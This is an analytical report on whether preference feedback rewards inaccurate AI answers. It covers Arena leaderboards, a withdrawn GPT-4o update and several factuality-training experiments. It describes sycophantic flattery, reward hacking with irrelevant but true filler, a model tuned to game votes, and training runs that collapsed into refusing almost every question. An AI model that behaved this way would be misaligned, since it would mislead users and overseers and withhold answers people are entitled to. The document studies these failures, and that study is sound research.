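El and Zou's simulated audiences compared two messages that promoted the same product or candidate, or covered the same news story. The audiences could not see the source text, so they could not know whether the case was really silicone. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task had the same limitation. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up information. Real customers would also learn what the case was made of when it arrived, and their returns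 and reviews could count against the seller.

Avoiding the truth can also help a model persuade, but it rarely helps in ordinary question answering. An honest account of a product's faults may lose a sale, and a fair summary of the other side's case may leave a voter unconvinced. An annotator who asks when a composer was born, however, has no stake in the date. For most factual questions, a true answer can be just as appealing as a false one if the model knows it. The main exceptions are questions where the user is attached to a mistaken belief or the honest reply is "I don't know".

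## Evidence from public leaderboards and deployed assistants

Public leaderboards and deployed assistants record preferences from people asking their own questions, in far larger numbers than any experiment. But nobody assigns style or accuracy at random, and released models differ from one another in many ways at once. The records are fairly good evidence of what users reward, though much weaker evidence of how those rewards affect accuracy.

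### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena began as a project of LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. On November 22, 2026, its main text leaderboard covered 427 models and about 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Arena turns votes into ratings. A logistic regression fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, estimating one coefficient for each language model rather than a reward for each answer. Arena then rescales the coefficients so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

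A small lead on this scale predicts a win rate only slightly above half. A model that is 20 points ahead should win about 53% of decisive votes, and one that is 100 points ahead should win 64%. In November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, so the leader should have beaten the fifteenth model about 55% of the time.

Arena removes some votes before fitting the regression, without checking whether the winning answers were true. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it limits prompts that many people submit, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering. It also drops votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

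### Style control and its coefficients

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, partly to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude models so low. The method added four features to the regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

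The regression then estimates a coefficient for every model and every style feature at the same time. The model coefficients become the adjusted ratings. LMSYS published these style coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

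LMSYS rescaled the features so that their coefficients are comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival should win 56% of the time when the models are otherwise equal, an advantage equal to about 43 rating points. The same increase in lists raises the chance of winning only to 50.8%.

Most of the apparent effect of lists seems to come from length. The list coefficient is 0.111 when the regression includes only Markdown and 0.031 when it also includes length.

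LMSYS's small formatting coefficients are hard to reconcile with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown in Arena votes. But Movva and colleagues estimated the effect of using Markdown at all, while LMSYS estimated the effect of using somewhat more of one element and divided the credit among three overlapping ones. LMSYS also gave every model its own coefficient, which can absorb part of the benefit if a model formats nearly all its answers the same way. The small coefficients are therefore weak evidence that voters don't care about formatting.

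### How the ranks moved

Before the adjustment, four of the five models below shared sixth place. The table shows their overall ranks with each kind of control.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

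Voters had rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 mini about equally, but style control put them 14 places apart. The changes were similar on hard prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th. The overall leader, a version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, stayed first under every kind of control.

LMSYS describes length as the dominant style factor, yet Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini moved further when the regression controlled only for Markdown. A coefficient gives the average effect of a feature across all votes, while a model's rank also depends on how unusual its style is. A model that writes much plainer answers than other models can rank much lower even if voters only slightly prefer formatting. The Markdown features also capture some of the effect of length when the regression leaves length out.

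### What style control leaves out

Style control has no term for assertiveness or truth. Suppose two models write equally long answers with the same formatting, but one hedges and the other doesn't, and voters choose the unhedged answer 60% of the time. The regression will attribute the whole advantage to the unhedged model and put it about 70 points ahead. It would do the same if the advantage came from false details that voters believed.

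Like length control on AlpacaEval, the correction can remove too much. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may be better, for instance when they show the reasoning behind a solution.

Arena has added other features over time. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji counts and sorts answers into five levels from very negative to very positive. Arena calls this analysis observational and leaves other emotional and psychological aspects of style to future work. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two more biases in votes it collects partway through ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

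The familiarity effect shows that something with no bearing on quality can influence votes in a real conversation. But finding the false claims in millions of answers is much harder than having software record which company's model wrote the earlier turns.

A fact-checked sample would probably be enough to estimate how much voters penalize errors at a given length and format. Researchers could count the errors in, say, 5,000 pairs of answers to factual questions and add the difference in errors to Arena's regression. The coefficient on that difference would estimate the penalty. The adjusted ratings would not be suitable for ranking models, since controlling for errors would remove the credit a model earns for being accurate.

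### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1,417, which put it second overall. Meta's announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", which was not the downloadable version. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized for human preference. It also published more than 2,000 of that model's battles, and its early analysis found that style and tone were an important factor.

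In an interview excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called many such benchmarks "quite easily gameable." He said that Meta's team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning.

The released version now ranks 260th on Arena's text leaderboard. Newer models have pushed it down, so its position relative to older models is more informative. It ranks below both entries for its predecessor, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, and below the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Votes from Arena's users had earlier placed a different version with the same name near the top of the leaderboard.

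The case is strong evidence that a developer can raise a model's preference rating substantially by optimizing for it. The experimental version still ranked fifth with style control, so the control removed only part of the gain. Voters evidently liked more than length and Markdown, which fits LMArena's remark about tone.

The Maverick case is not evidence that the tuning made the model less accurate. LMArena released prompts, answers and votes, but no error counts, and Meta didn't describe the tuning in enough detail to show what else changed. Researchers could still check the factual claims in the published battles, but a fair test would also need the released version's answers to the same prompts.

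In September 2025, Arena began labeling ratings from developers' anonymous pre-release tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. The label helps when a model changes between testing and release, but makes no difference when a company releases the tuned version, which its customers may well prefer.

### Citations in Search Arena

Arena also compares assistants that search the web and cite what they find. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 24,000 conversations with such assistants, about half of which included a user's vote. Users favored answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims they were cited for.

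Arena voters seem to have rewarded the number of links in an answer more than what the linked pages said, even though they could check a citation with one click. This result comes closer than the other Arena results to separating the appearance of accuracy from accuracy itself. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could look facts up but still missed most errors in assertive answers.

However, a model may state something true and cite an irrelevant page for it. The study was also observational, so answers with many citations may have been more thorough in other ways. It still shows that voters don't reliably penalize irrelevant citations, and a model trained on such votes would gain by adding links whether or not they supported its claims.

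Ordinary style control wouldn't remove this advantage because it doesn't count citations. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it switched the search leaderboard to plain Bradley-Terry ratings while it studied the difference. Those ratings included any benefit a model got from extra links.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Leaderboard votes don't necessarily affect a model's training, but feedback from an assistant's users sometimes does. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become flattering and far too agreeable.

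In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

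A new signal can reverse a model's behavior without being the largest part of the reward. Suppose the main reward model scores an honest correction one point above a flattering reply, and the thumbs data scores the flattering reply two points above the correction. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, flattery comes out ahead once the thumbs data has more than a third of the weight. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

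OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision. A developer who relies on win rates would likewise see good results if a model became more popular and less accurate.

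The failure was mainly sycophancy, though, and much sycophancy contains no false statement. Telling a user that a poor business plan is brilliant is bad advice, but a fact-checker couldn't mark it as an error. OpenAI did not report that the updated model made more mistakes on factual questions. Sycophancy reduces accuracy when the model endorses a user's false belief, and how often that happened is unknown.

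A thumbs-up also differs from a choice between two answers because the person giving it sees only one reply, often about their own idea, and has no more critical reply to compare it with. This kind of feedback therefore probably favours agreement more strongly than Sharma and colleagues' experiment could measure.

### Measuring how often models guess

The best current figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. When it launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) criticized other tests for rewarding guesses, much as Kalai and colleagues had. All but three of the models it tested then were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

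Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of its answers are false.

A small model can do well on this measure by declining often. LFM3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A very knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still make few errors in total. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning effort, answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable is wrong on about 12% of questions. Its hallucination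 rate is roughly 57%, because those errors make up that share of the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, by contrast, was 11% in October 2026. It would have been wrong on only 11% of the questions even if it had answered none correctly, so it must make fewer errors than Fable. Fable has the higher net score because it also gives more correct answers. As on SimpleQA, the choice between them depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

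### Do higher-ranked models guess more?

In November 2026, the models ranked higher on Arena tended to guess less than those ranked lower, the opposite of what might be expected if users rewarded confident guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models. The figure for Fable is calculated above. High and max are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

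| Model | Arena rank, November 22 | Arena rating | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (high) | 1,527 | 11% (high) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd (high) | 1,520 | 4% (high) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (high) | 1,507 | 50% (max) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th (max) | 1,502 | about 57% (max) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in the top 15 | – | 59% (max) |

GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for only a few days, so Arena may not have ranked it yet. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been on the text leaderboard since September and was not in the top 15 either.

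Among the four models with a known rank, the ones that users prefer tend to guess less. But if rank and guessing were unrelated, a pattern at least this strong would still appear among four models about one time in six. The models also aren't independent, since two come from Google and two from Anthropic, so the table may show little more than a difference between the two companies.

Slightly older models show the opposite pattern. Early in 2026, BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* listed Gemini 3 Pro first on Arena, with a rating of 1,489. Its hallucination rate on the original version of AA-Omniscience was 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro now ranks 24th on Arena, still well ahead of Sonnet 4.5, whose higher-ranked entry of two is 76th.

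Version 1.1 of the benchmark has since dropped questions that had become too easy. That should affect the hallucination rate less than accuracy, because the rate excludes questions that a model gets right. Google therefore seems to have held first place on Arena with two models, one that guessed on nearly nine in ten of the questions it couldn't answer and another that guessed on about one in ten. A model can evidently rank high whether it guesses often or rarely.

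### Why a few models cannot settle the cause

Guessing may have little effect on an Arena rating because most chats don't depend on an obscure fact. Suppose 5% of prompts ask for something the model doesn't know, and that guessing wins 70% of those comparisons while abstaining wins half. Guessing every time would then raise the model's win rate by one percentage point, or about seven rating points. Carbon leads Argon by seven points, but ordinary differences in writing, reasoning or helpfulness could easily hide an effect of this size.

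Reasoning effort also complicates the comparison. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Both settings presumably use the same trained model, so preference training can't explain the difference. For Claude Opus 5.5, the 50% figure comes from maximum effort, but Arena used high effort, so the version people voted on may guess more or less often than the version behind that figure.

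Users also have other reasons to like or dislike a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative, which he attributes to the model being poor at working out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making its new models nice to work with. If Astra turns out to rank low, the reason may be unrelated to its 59% hallucination rate.

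Developers can reduce guessing directly, without changing anything voters notice. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement on its overall index, which includes AA-Omniscience, to fewer hallucinations. A company that wants to do well on such an index has reason to train its models to abstain, whatever its preference data rewards. The low hallucination rates of Google's models could reflect that incentive, a different kind of preference data, or something else in training that Google hasn't described.

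Argon and Carbon are the closest to a controlled comparison, because one company released them weeks apart and both organizations tested them at high effort. Carbon has the higher Arena rating, and Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article on Carbon's launch, notes that its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. This is consistent with a model winning more comparisons while guessing more, but Carbon also improved at coding, knowledge work and reasoning, any of which could have won it votes. The rating gap is also small enough that Carbon should beat Argon only about 51% of the time.

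A proper test would take two versions of one model that differ only in their preference training, enter them on Arena, and measure both on factual questions at the same effort setting. Companies already make many such versions during development, but they rarely publish this comparison. The Maverick case shows that at least one company has tested a preference-tuned version on Arena before release.

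## Training experiments that add factual accuracy to the preference signal

If training on preference pairs in which the preferred answer is false makes a model less accurate, correcting those pairs should restore its accuracy. Chaduvula and colleagues came close to testing this with F-DPO, published in January 2026. Other researchers have put accuracy directly into the reward, or rewarded models for saying that they don't know.

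### How F-DPO changes the pairs and the loss

Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection and had GPT-4o mini mark each answer as factual or hallucinated. To get more false answers, they had a language model add two or three errors to correct ones while keeping the answers fluent and confident. After balancing the kinds of pair, they had 45,000 pairs.

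F-DPO swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. After the swaps, 20,000 pairs had a factual preferred answer and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 had two factual answers, and the remaining 10,000 had two hallucinated answers.

F-DPO also gives more weight to pairs with one true and one false answer, by subtracting βλ from the DPO margin m before computing the loss. Under standard DPO, a pair's weight is βσ(−m), which falls to about 5% of β when m reaches 3. F-DPO changes the weight to βσ(βλ − m). With λ = 100, as in the main experiments, and β = 0.1, a common setting, the weight stays close to β until m approaches 10. Training therefore keeps increasing the margin on these pairs long after standard DPO would have nearly stopped. Pairs whose answers have the same factuality label get the ordinary DPO loss.

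The labels measure more than factual accuracy because GPT-4o mini was instructed to mark an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or unverifiable. An honest but heavily hedged answer could therefore count as a hallucination.

### Results for seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models that their developers had already post-trained. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

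| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised helpfulness scores in all seven models, so the five whose hallucination rates rose got higher helpfulness ratings from the grader while making more serious errors.

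F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than standard DPO in all seven models, and a lower rate than the starting model in all but Gemma 2 2B. With the corrected pairs, helpfulness on the held-out prompts was also higher than with standard DPO in all seven.

### The effect of swapping labels alone

The most informative comparison is between standard DPO with and without the swapped labels, because the prompts, answers and loss are the same. Chaduvula and colleagues report this comparison for five of the models, along with a version with the extra margin but no swaps.

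| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Swaps only | Margin only | Both (F-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Standard DPO had raised the rate in four of these five models. In all four, swapping the labels brought it back to about the starting level or below. This is good evidence that the false winners caused the increase.

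However, swapping a misordered pair both stops training from favoring the false answer and makes it favor the true one. Deleting the misordered pairs would have separated these effects, and the margin-only version may come close to doing that. In the published formula, the margin of an unswapped misordered pair increases by βλ instead of decreasing, which reduces the pair's weight to almost nothing. If the code follows the formula, the margin-only version practically ignored these pairs. It hallucinated less than standard DPO in all five models, but it also gave extra weight to the correctly ordered pairs, so its results don't show the effect of deletion alone.

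A bigger problem is that Chaduvula and colleagues don't say how many of the false winners were synthetic. The standard DPO baseline used the same 45,000 pairs with the original labels. If the synthetic errors often appeared in preferred answers, the baseline learned to prefer errors that no annotator had chosen, and its higher hallucination rate is weak evidence about ordinary preference data. Training standard DPO on the unmodified Skywork pairs would have shown whether ordinary data has the same effect. The experiment is much better evidence that false winners can do harm than that ordinary datasets contain enough of them to do so.

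### One model as labeler and grader

GPT-4o mini both labeled the training pairs and graded the trained models, so F-DPO may have taught the models to give answers that GPT-4o mini rates as factual, including some that are false. GPT-4o mini's factuality scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers, so this could have happened to some extent.

Some of the factuality scores had little to do with facts. One prompt asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The standard DPO model complied and got a factuality score of 1 because its answer promoted illegal and unethical actions. The F-DPO model refused and got a 9. Part of the fall in "hallucination" may therefore come from more frequent refusals of harmful requests.

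The improvement was also much smaller on AlpacaEval, whose prompts did not come from Skywork. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in six of the seven models, though usually by less than two percentage points. Compared with the starting models, F-DPO lowered the rate in four and raised it in three. It raised the rate from 1.7% to 3.0% in Qwen3 8B, the model that had improved most on the held-out Skywork prompts. That model's helpfulness score was also slightly lower with F-DPO than with standard DPO (8.00 against 8.21 out of 10).

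Other methods have had the same problem with unfamiliar prompts. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that tuning models on factuality preferences improved accuracy outside the training domain very little, if at all.

TruthfulQA provides a check that doesn't depend on GPT-4o mini. On 500 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 14B chose the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The drop after standard DPO is 14 questions and could be chance. The larger gain after F-DPO is less likely to be chance, but it may partly reflect surface features that give away many answers on this test. SFT on factually correct answers lowered the score to 39.3%, which fits the finding from FLAME's pilot that accurate examples alone do not make a model accurate.

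### A reward for accuracy, detail and relevance

F-DPO corrects a fixed set of pairs before training begins. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) instead checked new answers as the model wrote them. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

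The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ·B

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that search results support, both counted by a faster version of VeriScore. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and badly formatted answers get −1. (This λ has nothing to do with F-DPO's.)

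Adding 1 to the denominator makes it harder to score well on precision by writing very little, because a single correct claim then gets 0.5, while ten get 0.91. But the model can still raise its score with true statements that don't answer the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

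Chen and colleagues tested different combinations of the terms. The figures are averages over six sets of factual prompts, with GPT-4o judging each trained model against the original.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% (by definition) |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
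| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail scored best of the five on the usual accuracy measures, but GPT-4o, the preference judge, preferred its answers least. A closer look showed that the model had padded them with general facts of little relevance to the question. Here the judge detected a real fault that the fact-checker could not. Chen and colleagues chose as their main result the model rewarded for precision and relevance, which has no separate reward term for detail.

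That model made about half as many unsupported claims as the original and more supported ones, yet it won only 54.4% of comparisons. Either the improvement in accuracy had little effect on GPT-4o's choices, or the answers became worse in some other way that offset it.

### Why the DPO baseline matched lengths

Chen and colleagues also trained a DPO version for comparison. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, scored their precision, and paired the two that differed most, provided that the gap was more than 10 percentage points and the lengths were within about 10% of each other. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false claims. Without the length limit, the preferred answers would usually have been shorter, and DPO could have taught the model to be brief instead of accurate.

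Length matching worked as intended. The DPO model reached a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the main model, and made slightly more supported claims than the original. But it won only 37.8% of comparisons. The DPO pairs ignored relevance, which the main model's reward included, so this result doesn't show that DPO is a worse method than GRPO. GRPO with the precision reward alone won 43.5%, so the relevance term probably accounts for about 11 of the 17 points between the DPO model and the main model.

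### Reasoning models that won with less accurate answers

In the same paper, before training anything, Chen and colleagues compared two well-known reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length before answering. Popularity and accuracy moved in opposite directions in this comparison.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
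| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

QwQ included more correct facts than Qwen 2.5, but at these rates it also made roughly twice as many unsupported claims. GPT-4o preferred QwQ in more than two thirds of comparisons. R1 gave fewer correct facts than V3, and a smaller share of its facts were correct, yet it still won more often than it lost.

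Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models became less factual because developers focused on mathematics and code during reinforcement learning, so preference training may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the judge favored the less accurate model in both cases. No people judged these answers or checked their claims.

### Five methods, reproduced

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual, including FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting.

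| Method | How it trains | What the reproduction found |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO, partly on pairs ranked by precision | More accurate than standard DPO, but with a much lower win rate than published |
| FactAlign | KTO, which labels single answers as good or bad | The released model improved on its base; a retrained one got worse |
| KnowRL | GRPO, with different rewards for right, wrong and refused answers | The reported score rose, but because the model refused most questions |
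| FactGRPO | GRPO, with the reward described above | Slightly higher precision and fewer supported claims, after a tenth of the training |
| FAITH | PPO, with an estimate of whether the model knows the answer | Small gains on two of four datasets; the model never refused |

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five. The released code often differed from the paper, and FLAME had no released code or reward models, so they had to use substitutes.

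A replication of FLAME with new 70B models independently confirmed that DPO on self-graded pairs can raise a model's win rate while lowering its factual precision. Standard DPO beat SFT in 73.9% of comparisons (72.9% in the original) and lowered precision on biographies from 53.9% to 51.6%. FLAME's remedy for this problem did not reproduce as well.

In this version, FLAME's own training kept biography precision at 54.2%, 2.6 points above standard DPO, compared with a 5.6-point lead in the original. But the judge clearly preferred the less accurate model. FLAME's win rate against standard DPO was 37.7%, or 38.6% after correcting for length, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 51.2%. The substitute reward models or the newer GPT-4 judge may explain the gap, but it is impossible to tell from a single training run. Even so, the original finding that factuality training does not lower preference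 win rates now looks much less secure.

### The common benchmark

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and measured them the same way. The last column includes only claims that are both supported and relevant to the prompt.

| Model | TruthfulQA, correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
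| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which is an artifact of its answering biography requests in about three words. The other was in FactGRPO's F1@K for relevant claims on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. That gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues used a slightly higher K.

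FactGRPO lost 18 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH lost 25, nearly all from their SFT stages. FAITH's SFT examples were very short answers to quiz questions, so the model learned to write very short answers to everything. In all four methods with a separate SFT stage, the reinforcement learning or DPO that followed changed the results very little.

### Rewards that miss their target

Amatya and colleagues conclude that these rewards favor length, format or brevity more than accuracy. KnowRL's reward was designed for short questions with known answers. On longer prompts, most of it stopped working, and the model's answers became longer and less precise. FactGRPO's reward counts any supported claim, even if it is irrelevant. In one answer, the model said it knew nothing about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for precision.

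The relevance term in FactGRPO's reward can add at most 0.1, so it could hardly have made up for this. The term was accidentally left out of the first run, and restoring it made no measurable difference, although Chen and colleagues had found a large effect on win rates with full training.

The reward may not have caused this filler, however. Relevance filtering also lowered the untrained model's precision, from 35.1% to 28.3%, a larger drop than FactGRPO's. At this small training budget, the reward seems to have left an existing tendency in place rather than created a new one.

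### How much the measurement matters

The scores depended more on how they were measured than on the training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the untrained model to above it. Changing K, the target number of claims, lowered the untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades.

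Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so roughly a third of the rejected claims had support that it missed. Error counts based on VeriScore, including those of Chen and colleagues, are therefore probably too high. Comparisons between models are safer, as long as VeriScore rejects supported claims equally often for each model.

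### How far the reproduction can go

The common benchmark is weak evidence that the methods don't work. It used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained it once with each method, updating only a small set of added weights. FactGRPO ran for about 400 training steps instead of roughly 3,700. FLAME's central idea is that a model should learn from its own answers, but in this test the Llama 3.1 model learned from answers written by people and by Llama 2 70B.

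In the original study, FactGRPO's SFT stage alone raised biography precision by 10.6 points. Amatya and colleagues used the same released examples for that stage and gained only 0.2 points, so a short reinforcement learning run doesn't explain everything. The two studies used different sets of biographies and may have trained the model differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the published improvement depends on details of the setup.

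F-DPO was not among the five methods, so its results still have no independent check.

### Paying a model to abstain

Correcting preference pairs does little for questions the model can only guess at, so some researchers reward abstention directly. *KARL* (2026) describes earlier methods that used preference pairs ranking an abstention above a hallucination. These methods work but need a lot of carefully prepared data. Much recent training uses automatic checks of correctness instead, which usually makes models more confident and less willing to abstain.

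The usual remedy is to reward correct answers most, abstentions less and wrong answers least. If these rewards are c, a and w, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (a − w)/(c − w). *TIAR* (2026) cites earlier work in which three-level rewards reduced hallucination compared with right-or-wrong rewards.

KnowRL shows how the cost can get out of hand. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should refuse unless it is at least two thirds sure. On 500 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues found these results for the released model:

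| Outcome | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Refused | 51 | 465 |
| Reported accuracy (refusals excluded) | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The reported accuracy nearly tripled even though the model answered fewer questions correctly, so a reader of the published figure would mistakenly think that the model knew more. Refusing was still sensible, because the model had been wrong on 98% of the questions it tried. With a one-point penalty for errors, its score would have improved from −431 to −31.

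In four of Amatya and colleagues' five KnowRL training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the training questions. The fifth run, which began with SFT and used a lower learning rate, avoided this collapse. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so once every answer is a refusal, it has nothing to learn from and the model cannot easily recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse and proposes a repair.

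### Keeping a model willing to answer

The simplest protection is to reward a model for abstaining, but less than for a correct answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward and found that moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward sets the trade-off between errors and unanswered questions, so a developer has to decide how many correct answers to give up for each error avoided.

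*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains assistants that search before they answer, and sets the reward separately for each question. It first estimates how often a version of the model that never abstains gets the question right. It treats any estimate below 5% as 5%, so that the model doesn't start abstaining on hard questions too early. A further penalty, which changes during training, limits how often the model abstains.

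*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler rule. An answer earns 1 if retrieved documents support everything in it and 0 if anything is wrong, and an honest "I do not know" also earns 1. In theory, a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the trained model from abstaining all the time. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and abstentions by the same factor, so their ratio on each question stays the same.

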